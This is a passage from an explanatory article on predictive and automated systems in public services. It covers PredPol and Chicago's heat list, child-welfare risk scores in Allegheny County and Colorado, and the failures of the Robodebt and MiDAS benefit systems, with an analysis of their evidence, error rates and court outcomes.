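The later Los Angeles paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), is also the best field test of racial bias. It compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days, and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests in each division did not rise, although arrests inside the marked boxes were about twice as common on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests in the boxes to the higher crime rate there, since arrests per crime were similar or lower.

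This is reassuring only about whether officers arrested a different mix of people when the algorithm replaced the analyst. If the police were already arresting too many Black and Latino residents, they could have continued to do so at the same rate under both maps. The study also left out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, which number about 1.5 million a year, are arrests.

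This result is compatible with the Oakland simulation because the Los Angeles system used crimes that victims mostly report themselves, so patrols had less influence on its data. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if police use similar methods to forecast arrests or offences that officers have more discretion to pursue.

Even if arrests didn't change, PredPol could still target neighbourhoods unequally. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed forecasts for 38 places across the United States and found that the software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. That could reflect where crime happened, who reported it or where police had patrolled before, and the forecasts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

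### Was PredPol wrong more than 99% of the time?

Plainfield, New Jersey, gave The Markup a rare chance to check PredPol's forecasts because the forecasts had almost no effect on where police went. The police department paid $20,500 for a first year of the software, but officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes it marked between February and December 2018. The department said that even those visits were coincidences.

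For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup's reporters tested the forecasts after removing the boxes that officers had visited, which left 23,631. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in that box during that shift. Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, or under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

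The success rate is a harsh measure, because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types while the software marked 80 boxes a day. If each of those crimes had happened in a different marked box, the success rate would still have been 1.4%. In the Los Angeles trial, fewer than 1% of the algorithm's boxes contained a target crime, and the analysts' boxes contained one about half as often. As with benefit fraud, the base rate is so low that even a good forecast will usually be wrong.

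A fairer measure is the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, compared with the share a simpler method would have predicted. The software's boxes contained 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. For robbery and aggravated assault, they contained 20 of 139, or 14%. On an average day, the boxes for those two crimes covered at most 4% of Plainfield's roughly six square miles, and each was active for less than half the day. Boxes placed at random would therefore have contained about 2% of those crimes. For burglary, the software's boxes contained 7%, compared with roughly 3% for random boxes.

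So The Markup's description of the software as only slightly better than throwing darts at a map is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. But a police department wouldn't choose patrol locations at random. Crime clusters heavily, and one study in Seattle found that half of reported incidents happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. An officer who knew the area, or a map of last year's crimes, might have matched the software for free. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions.

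The harm from false alarms again depends on how police respond. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that sending police to places without crime can do damage. Driving past a wrongly flagged area wastes a little fuel, but if officers stop whoever they find there, they may search many innocent people.

### Chicago and Los Angeles made lists of people

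Other systems forecast which people would be involved in violence, rather than where it would happen. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. Lum and Isaac recount that McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on the city's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subject List.

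The list was supposed to help prevent shootings. The police estimated each person's chance of becoming a "party to violence", which could mean either shooting someone or being shot. That is a strange thing to predict for guiding an officer, because a high score doesn't distinguish a likely victim, who needs protection, from a likely gunman, who may need watching.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot for RAND in *Predictions Put Into Practice*. People on the list were no less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that although the programme was meant to prevent violence, some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

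Chicago kept developing its models anyway, spending ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on them. In January 2020 the city's Office of Inspector General published an *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*. The office was concerned that the scores were unreliable, that officers lacked proper training and that the department did not adequately control access to the data. It also objected that people could suffer consequences because of arrests that never led to a conviction.

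By then the programme was over. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that the department had announced in August 2019 that it would stop using the scores when its grant ran out a month later. While the programme ran, the scores had appeared in arrest records, and police had used them to choose targets for arrest. The list included people whom prosecutors had never charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

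The Los Angeles police had their own list under a programme called LASER, which began in 2011 and ranked "chronic offenders" by a fixed points system rather than a learned score. People got points for things like gang membership and prior violent crimes, plus a point for each significant contact with the police. That last rule created a feedback loop, since officers who stopped someone because of a high score could raise the score by stopping them. The department ended the programme in 2019, after its inspector general found that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently.

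### What police use now

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company that sells gunshot detectors and patrol software, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that SoundThinking did not buy the crime-prediction code. Before it closed, Geolitica had already begun selling cheaper packages that only showed departments where their officers had been patrolling.

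American border agents have moved towards flagging individual drivers. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using number-plate cameras and an algorithm to flag vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents could then ask local police to stop them. In September 2026 Techdirt, a technology blog, relayed a 404 Media investigation which found that Border Patrol units were also analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who pulled over drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

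An unusual route is an even more distant proxy for smuggling than an arrest is for reoffending, and most people who take an unusual route probably have an innocent reason. A few large drug seizures would not show that such a system works. The agency would also need to count the stops where officers found nothing, and compare the overall results with those from stops of drivers the algorithm did not flag.

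The EU now bans some crime predictions about individuals, but British plans mostly concern places. In August 2025 the British government said it wanted an AI-assisted map to forecast crime across England and Wales by 2030. *The predictors of police demand*, published by the Home Office in July 2026, reviews evidence on what could help forces anticipate demand for their services. West Midlands Police already has a model that predicts knife crime.

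The risk of a feedback loop from that kind of model depends on which knife crimes it counts. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which lists the West Midlands model as an example of hotspot forecasting, warns that the risk is greater for offences that police discover through stop and search. Police usually discover knife carrying this way. They are more likely to learn of a stabbing without a patrol, because the victim may need hospital treatment. A force that forecasts stabbings would have fewer cases to learn from, but its searches would influence the next map much less.

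## Did screening scores help protect children?

Child-protection scores are also forecasts made from an agency's own records, so the police examples give some reason to distrust them. Better evidence on whether they help comes from Colorado, where researchers tested one in a randomised trial and measured the results with hospital records, which the agency had no part in creating.

The same designers had already built the best-known system of this kind, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. Twenty-six states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

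### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool plays no part in those decisions. The tool covers the roughly 80% of reports that concern problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, where staff can choose whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how the original version worked.

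1. A caseworker takes the call, gathers information about the family and recommends whether to investigate.
2. The caseworker runs the tool, which draws on county records about the people named in the report.
3. One model estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again within two years if the county does not investigate. Another estimates the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years if it does.
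4. Each model gives every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest. If one child scores 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scores 10 and 3, the screen shows 15.
5. A supervisor reads the report and the score, then decides.

The software labels scores of 15 or more "high risk". If a child's foster-care score is at least 18, the software marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, but the supervisor can decline to investigate if they record a reason.

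### What the score predicts

On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood of "harm" within two years. The models actually predict new reports and entry into foster care, and the county has a large say in who enters foster care. As with arrests, a score could therefore look accurate while repeating the county's biases.

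The proxy still contains information about danger. Coston and colleagues cite research in which children with high foster-care scores were more likely to later go to hospital with an injury.

A separate problem is that some families leave far more data than others. Liu and colleagues note that the county links 21 sources, including child protection, the jail, and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2017 that the system held records on about a million people. A mother leaves a record there if she gets help for depression through a public programme, but not if she pays a private therapist.

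Critics therefore argue that appearing in these databases is mostly a sign of poverty. The designers reply that the extra data can make predictions more accurate. Both could be right, but greater accuracy doesn't make it fair to treat one mother as riskier because she couldn't afford a private therapist. The second version of the tool, introduced in November 2018, stopped using public assistance data and added birth records.

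More data may not help much. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, for 15-year-olds and their families, using detailed information collected since the children's birth. The best models were only slightly better than a simple model with four inputs.

Foster care is probably easier to predict, because a family's past dealings with an agency are a good guide to its future ones. The Allegheny score correctly ranks a child who later enters foster care above one who does not about 72% of the time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports 76% for the Colorado tool, and attributes most of that tool's predictive power to the household's history with child protection.

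### What workers did with the scores

Cheng and colleagues measured how much the county's staff changed the outcome by comparing the staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child who scores 15 or more. They first reported that the rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, compared with 9 under the staff. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

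| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers made less unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and the gap barely changed from what it had been before. The comparison also slightly favors the workers, since they investigated only 47% of these children and the hypothetical rule would have investigated 59%. Even so, under the rule a Black child would have been 1.36 times as likely as a white child to be investigated, compared with 1.16 times under the workers.

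The corrected data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers. In the original analysis, the tool was right about 51.0% of children and the workers about 46.5%. After the correction, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues decided they could no longer say which was more accurate. Selective labels would make the question hard to settle with any dataset.

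Interviews with 13 staff suggest that they disagreed with the tool because they had heard the call and cared about what was happening to the child now. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post about the study, quotes one worker who dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Managers had told staff little about how the tool worked, and some staff had made a group game of figuring it out.

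A software fault let researchers test whether staff would follow a wrong score. During roughly the first year and a half, some database queries returned zeros in place of real values. Most of the displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the cases where they were not.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% in the second.

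Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the software wrongly marked as mandatory, not much below the 66% for all reports with that mark. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, but the mark probably also sent investigators to families that did not.

This is a better record than human reviewers have in many other systems. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records, which had the correct information. Staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Somebody hired today has never screened calls without a score, and we can't tell from the study whether they would catch the same mistakes.

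### The audit and the county's answers

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) examined the tool's design in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, lists three of their objections: risk by association, excessive data collection, and no way to amend old records.

The tool uses records about everybody named in a report and shows the household's highest score, so one relative's history can make the whole family look dangerous. A parent who went to jail or had psychiatric treatment years ago can do nothing to get rid of that record. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) describes the effect as "casting permanent suspicion" on these families. Since behavioural health records often reveal a disability, the tool may also count disability against parents. Popular Science's *The DOJ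 is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* cited an Associated Press report that several people had filed formal complaints with the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.

These objections would apply even if the tool were accurate. A family may reasonably feel wronged if the county uses the family's request for help as evidence against them.

The county consulted people before launch, but perhaps not the right ones. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the county counted six public meetings about the project as community input. The outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation were mostly professionals, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge. At the meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already had. That doesn't address the concern of a parent who agreed to treatment without expecting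 the records to count in a later neglect inquiry.

According to ACLU of Florida, the ACLU asked the county and the designers to comment on its draft and got no reply, but the county has answered critics elsewhere. In Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), it agreed with two ethicists it had consulted that not using the tool would raise "significant ethical issues" because the tool was more accurate than current practice. That argument depends on the accuracy claim, which the corrected data left uncertain.

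The county also says the tool reduces racial disparities. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* cites research in which the Black–white gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8, and the gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 points to 1.2.

The overall gap in the table above hardly moved, possibly because more Black children get high scores. If staff start treating high-scoring children of both races alike, and investigate more of them, the overall gap can stay about the same.

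Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a second Stanford evaluation, which looked at what happened to children later. The researchers compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. Removals from home within six months of an investigation fell significantly between the two periods. They fell less, and not significantly, among children whose reports the law required the county to investigate without the tool.

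That comparison group makes the result more believable, but the later period included a year of the pandemic, and the county had also changed other policies. The county credits the improvement to both the tool and those policy changes. The number of removals is also an imperfect measure of children's safety, since the county decides when to seek a removal.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided most of these problems. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five workers meet each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and the teams could see scores for only one of them. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated each child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

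The trial covered 4,681 children. The researchers measured harm by counting hospital visits of kinds associated with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
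| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The fall in injuries amounts to about three fewer admissions per 100 children. None of the six results meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, but all are in the same direction. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046.

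This evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them, and one alternative way of combining them gives a p-value of 0.100. The study was also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool. The tool probably did some good in this county, but a second trial of the same size could easily show a smaller effect.

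Surprisingly, the scores seem to have helped by improving teams' choices among children with similar scores. Teams did not investigate more families overall or shift their visits towards children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. The children whom teams chose not to investigate after seeing a score also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

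Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score didn't have to dig through a family's history and could focus more on the new allegation. Notes from the meetings fit this explanation. When teams had a score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody, and what was new or old in the family's situation. Still, the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded people to think about family history.

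The score would probably have worked less well without the workers. The researchers simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, children fared no better than when workers had the score, and it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families.

The trial provides weaker evidence about race than its supporters have claimed. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this difference largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children. Allegheny County's summary also lists a statistically significant reduction in hospitalisation disparities in Colorado. Grimon and Mills have since found that a statistical command produced an incorrect result, and they now say the reduction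 is not distinguishable from zero.

Evidence from nearby Douglas County suggests that a similar tool can have much less influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which had a score. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and explained away scores they disagreed with. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. This finding doesn't rule out the subtler effect on attention that Grimon and Mills propose. The wider Douglas County trial was too small to detect effects on children.

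### Why other agencies gave up

Illinois had a worse experience with Rapid Safety Feedback, an Eckerd Connects product for identifying children at risk of death or serious injury. Cheng and colleagues report that Illinois and Los Angeles County both dropped private tools after brief trials because the tools had high error rates and their workings were secret. Los Angeles later began developing a new model with the team behind the Allegheny tool.

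Deaths from abuse are much harder to predict than foster care placements because they are so rare. Suppose 20 of 100,000 reported children will die from abuse, and a tool flags 16 of them while wrongly flagging just 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,016 children and still miss four who will die. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, a child with the top score had an estimated 48% chance of entering foster care. An agency can use a 48% risk estimate, but a list that is wrong about 98% of the time would soon overwhelm its investigators.

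Oregon also dropped its screening algorithm in 2022. Grimon and Mills cite it as a state that turned away from these tools over fears of built-in bias. Those fears were reasonable, but neither Oregon's decision to drop its tool nor Allegheny County's decision to keep its own is evidence of whether the tools helped or harmed children.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain why the Colorado tool did better. Its designers have not disclosed which inputs the final model uses, and workers got no explanation of individual scores. But workers knew roughly what went into the model and, more importantly, what did not. It did not use the new allegation, so they knew the score was not a verdict on it. A language model that reads case notes, like the one tried with a Canadian agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), would make it harder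 to separate the score from the allegation.

Workers in the trial could also ignore the score. Requiring them to investigate the children with the highest scores would probably have added little. When teams that could see the score chose not to investigate children who scored 20, those children's later hospital records were, on average, only slightly worse than the typical child's in the trial. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most.

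An agency can also change what happens after a high score. Allegheny County has a second model, Hello Baby, which picks out the families with newborns that might benefit most from extra support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that this model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful. Its false alarms lead only to unneeded offers of help.

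## How did automated benefit systems raise so many false debts and fraud findings?

Recidivism scores, crime maps and child-welfare tools estimate something that nobody can see yet, but two of the largest failures in public benefits, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, involved almost no estimation. Both were automated systems that compared two sets of records, applied fixed rules to any difference and sent out bills. More than 400,000 people received Robodebt bills, and tens of thousands were accused of fraud through MiDAS.

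### How Robodebt turned a yearly total into a debt

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a programme that Australia's benefits agency, now called Services Australia, ran to recover overpayments. The agency dates the programme, which had several official names, from a pilot in early 2015 to late 2019. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the government adopted it as a budget measure, and it covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

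People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's figures covered much longer periods, often a whole year, so the agency used income averaging to compare the two.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit, earns nothing and correctly reports no income.

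1. The tax office's records show that she earned A$26,000 in the year.
2. The system divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight.
3. It compares that figure with the zeros she reported while on benefit, and concludes that she failed to declare A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights.
4. It recalculates her benefit. If the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she now "owes" A$500 for each fortnight, or A$6,500.

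Every record in this example is accurate, but the division assigns half of her wages to a period when she had no job. Averaging can also hide a real debt. If she had earned the whole A$26,000 while on benefit and declared none of it, the same calculation would detect only half of it.

Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so. Students were especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Someone who finishes a course in November and starts a job in December has five months of study and seven months of wages in the same Australian tax year.

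### Recipients had to disprove the debt

A government that claims a debt would normally have to prove that it exists, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it. The agency asked the recipient to explain the difference between the two sets of records. If the difference stayed unexplained, the agency could use the average to calculate a debt.

That could be very hard. A person who heard from the agency in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. Even people who kept records could fail. barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog, reproduces evidence given to a parliamentary committee by a youth worker with irregular shifts and three rates of pay. The worker told the benefits office that it was impossible to know the fortnight's earnings in advance, and staff said to guess. The worker then received a large debt and told the committee, "I gave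 them some payslips but that didn't change a thing."

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts between July 2015 and November 2019, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. The scheme was originally meant to cover 866,857 possible cases, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which Self-Employed Australia reposted.

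In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. It stopped raising debts on that basis the same month, and in 2020 it began refunding and cancelling earlier debts.

The Royal Commission went much further, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). It found that officials had engaged in "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, it named the people it was referring for civil or criminal action. It also criticised the bodies that should have acted as checks on the scheme, including the ombudsman and the tribunal that heard benefit appeals.

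Compensation took longer than the scheme lasted. In 2020 the government agreed to a first class action settlement valued at A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. People received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS notes that the 2020 settlement came before the Royal Commission's evidence. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024.

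The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides another A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, for a total of up to A$548.5 million (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment should be around A$3,800. People who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, more than all the debts the scheme ever raised.

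### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. A judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in a 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The system ran on "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency chose.

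The opinion follows several claimants through the system. One of them, Khadija Cole, had received unemployment benefits from March to June 2014.

1. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claims and the wages that employers reported. Cole's file showed wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June.
2. In February 2015, more than seven months after her benefits ended, the system posted a questionnaire about unreported wages to her online account. People with online accounts had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14.
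3. Cole did not answer. She says she never received the questionnaire or the e-mail telling her to check her account.
4. Two weeks after the questionnaire, the software moved her case from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, with a finding of fraud.
5. The agency demanded $4,706 in benefits and added a penalty of $18,824, exactly four times as much.
6. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. It then intercepted tax refunds, and if that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

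Cole says she first learned of the finding from a bill mailed to her in the summer of 2016. She filed for bankruptcy that October. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, lost $5,983.71 in tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016, after the agency sent its letters to an old address.

The identical weekly wages in Cole's file suggest that MiDAS used the same shortcut as Robodebt. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an earlier opinion in the litigation from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, recounts the plaintiffs' description of an "income-spreading" formula. They said MiDAS added up a person's income over a quarter and spread it evenly over the weeks, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them.

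Claimants who answered the questionnaire could still be found to have committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers triggered that finding even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS could not determine what anyone had intended. The form did not explain why the agency was suspicious or warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

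Cole and Mendyk both admitted fraud in later settlements with the agency, so their cases are better evidence of how the process worked than of its mistakes. Grant Bauserman's case is clearer evidence of a mistake. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's ruling in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency billed him $19,910 in December 2014. He protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. When it finally reviewed what he had sent, it found that he had been eligible for every payment and had hidden nothing. It declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned his money.

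### How many of the fraud findings were wrong?

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years, and that an initial review had found it wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the state had found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that review.

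The agency then reviewed every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) contains the results, and MIRS, a Michigan political news service, reported the total number of reversals.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
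|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% (43,928 cases) |

The full review is the better guide to the system's error rate because it covered more than the first batch of cases. It found an error rate of 85%, which means that roughly six of every seven people the computer accused on its own were wrongly accused, the same proportion as in the earlier example of an agency that treats every flag as an accusation.

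The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The state could still ask for that money back, but it had no grounds for calling these people frauds or charging them the penalty, which turned a $5,000 overpayment into a $25,000 debt.

The 44% figure gives little reason to trust the investigators' decisions, although they may have received harder cases. An investigator who applied the same logic tree to an unanswered questionnaire would have reached the same result as the computer.

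### What the courts did about MiDAS

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor told her that a fraud finding "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The Labor Department formally concluded in November that the practice had violated federal rules, according to a 2021 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

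The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced an agreement that ended a first federal lawsuit. The agency agreed to suspend collection on the automatic findings and review them. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely on the basis of a discrepancy detected by a computer.

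Getting damages was harder. Bauserman sued in 2015, and the state argued for years that he had sued too late and could not claim money for a breach of the state constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that he could seek damages. The justices were deciding whether the claim could go ahead, so they assumed the facts he alleged were true. The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) confirms.

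Few of the people accused of fraud through MiDAS got any of the settlement money. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency first estimated that about 40,000 people were affected. An earlier ruling on deadlines excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, or about 8% of the original estimate. Their lawyers said that each would get back more than the state had seized.

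The claimants did less well in federal court, where an appeals court ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of four remaining plaintiffs, including Cole and Mendyk (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The ruling relied on timing, since the agency had accused these four after their benefits ended and had sent notices months or years before it took any money. The judges found no earlier case that clearly made such a procedure unlawful, and they did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

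Teddy Broe, the other main plaintiff in Bauserman's lawsuit, had stopped using his online account because he no longer received benefits, so he missed the agency's messages. He ended up owing more than $8,000 and lost his tax refunds before the agency reversed its decision.

### Why the errors multiplied

Both systems treated a discrepancy as proof of debt or fraud. A mismatch between a yearly or quarterly income total and a weekly report is a good reason to investigate, but it can have many innocent causes. For example, the person may have started a job halfway through the period, or the employer may have recorded the wages in a different week.

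They also treated a failure to reply as an admission. Suppose that 1,000 people have mismatched records and 100 of them committed fraud. If 40% of the honest people and 40% of the dishonest ones don't answer a letter, the non-responders will be 360 honest people and 40 dishonest ones. Fraud is as common among them as in the whole group, so the agency learns nothing from their silence. Silence would be evidence of fraud only if dishonest people were less likely to reply. In Michigan, many people had an obvious innocent reason for not replying, since they had moved or gone back to work.

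The errors then grew with the number of cases, because a wrong rule produces the same error in every case it applies to. When a caseworker misreads a payslip, the mistake affects one file, and a colleague may well handle the next one correctly. A wrong rule also keeps affecting the same kinds of people, such as casual workers and students, so the errors do not cancel out.

More bills also led more people to complain, but the number of staff who could take their complaints did not rise to match. The plaintiffs in the federal case alleged that the state's auditor general had found the agency failed to answer well over 90% of calls about appeals. When an agency automates accusations but handles appeals by phone, it becomes less able to correct mistakes as it makes more of them.

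### Was the software to blame?

The defence offered by the companies behind MiDAS is partly right. FAST Enterprises, which built the system, argued that it had only coded the rules the agency gave it, and an agency witness agreed that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. The companies also called automatic fraud findings a "myth", arguing that MiDAS used no artificial intelligence and that agency employees had handled some of the plaintiffs' cases.

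The judge was unimpressed by the point about artificial intelligence, because the complaint was that rigid rules led to a fraud finding no matter who or what applied them. He also let the case against the companies continue, because FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and built the templates for its letters.

When the $20 million settlement won final approval, the agency's director said the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system" and promised a new one. But a new computer with the same logic trees would have produced the same findings. Robodebt's fault was also in its rules, since the software correctly carried out an unlawful calculation.

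Bad data is a more plausible explanation in Michigan than in Australia. Government Technology reported signs that something had gone wrong when the agency moved records into MiDAS from a 30-year-old mainframe, although officials would neither confirm nor deny it. Corrupted records could explain some false findings, but not the rule that treated an unanswered letter as intentional fraud. Often the data were accurate but did not show whether claimants had earned wages while on benefits. The agency's own review found cases in which an employer had correctly reported wages for a quarter, but the claimant had not earned them in the weeks spent on benefits.

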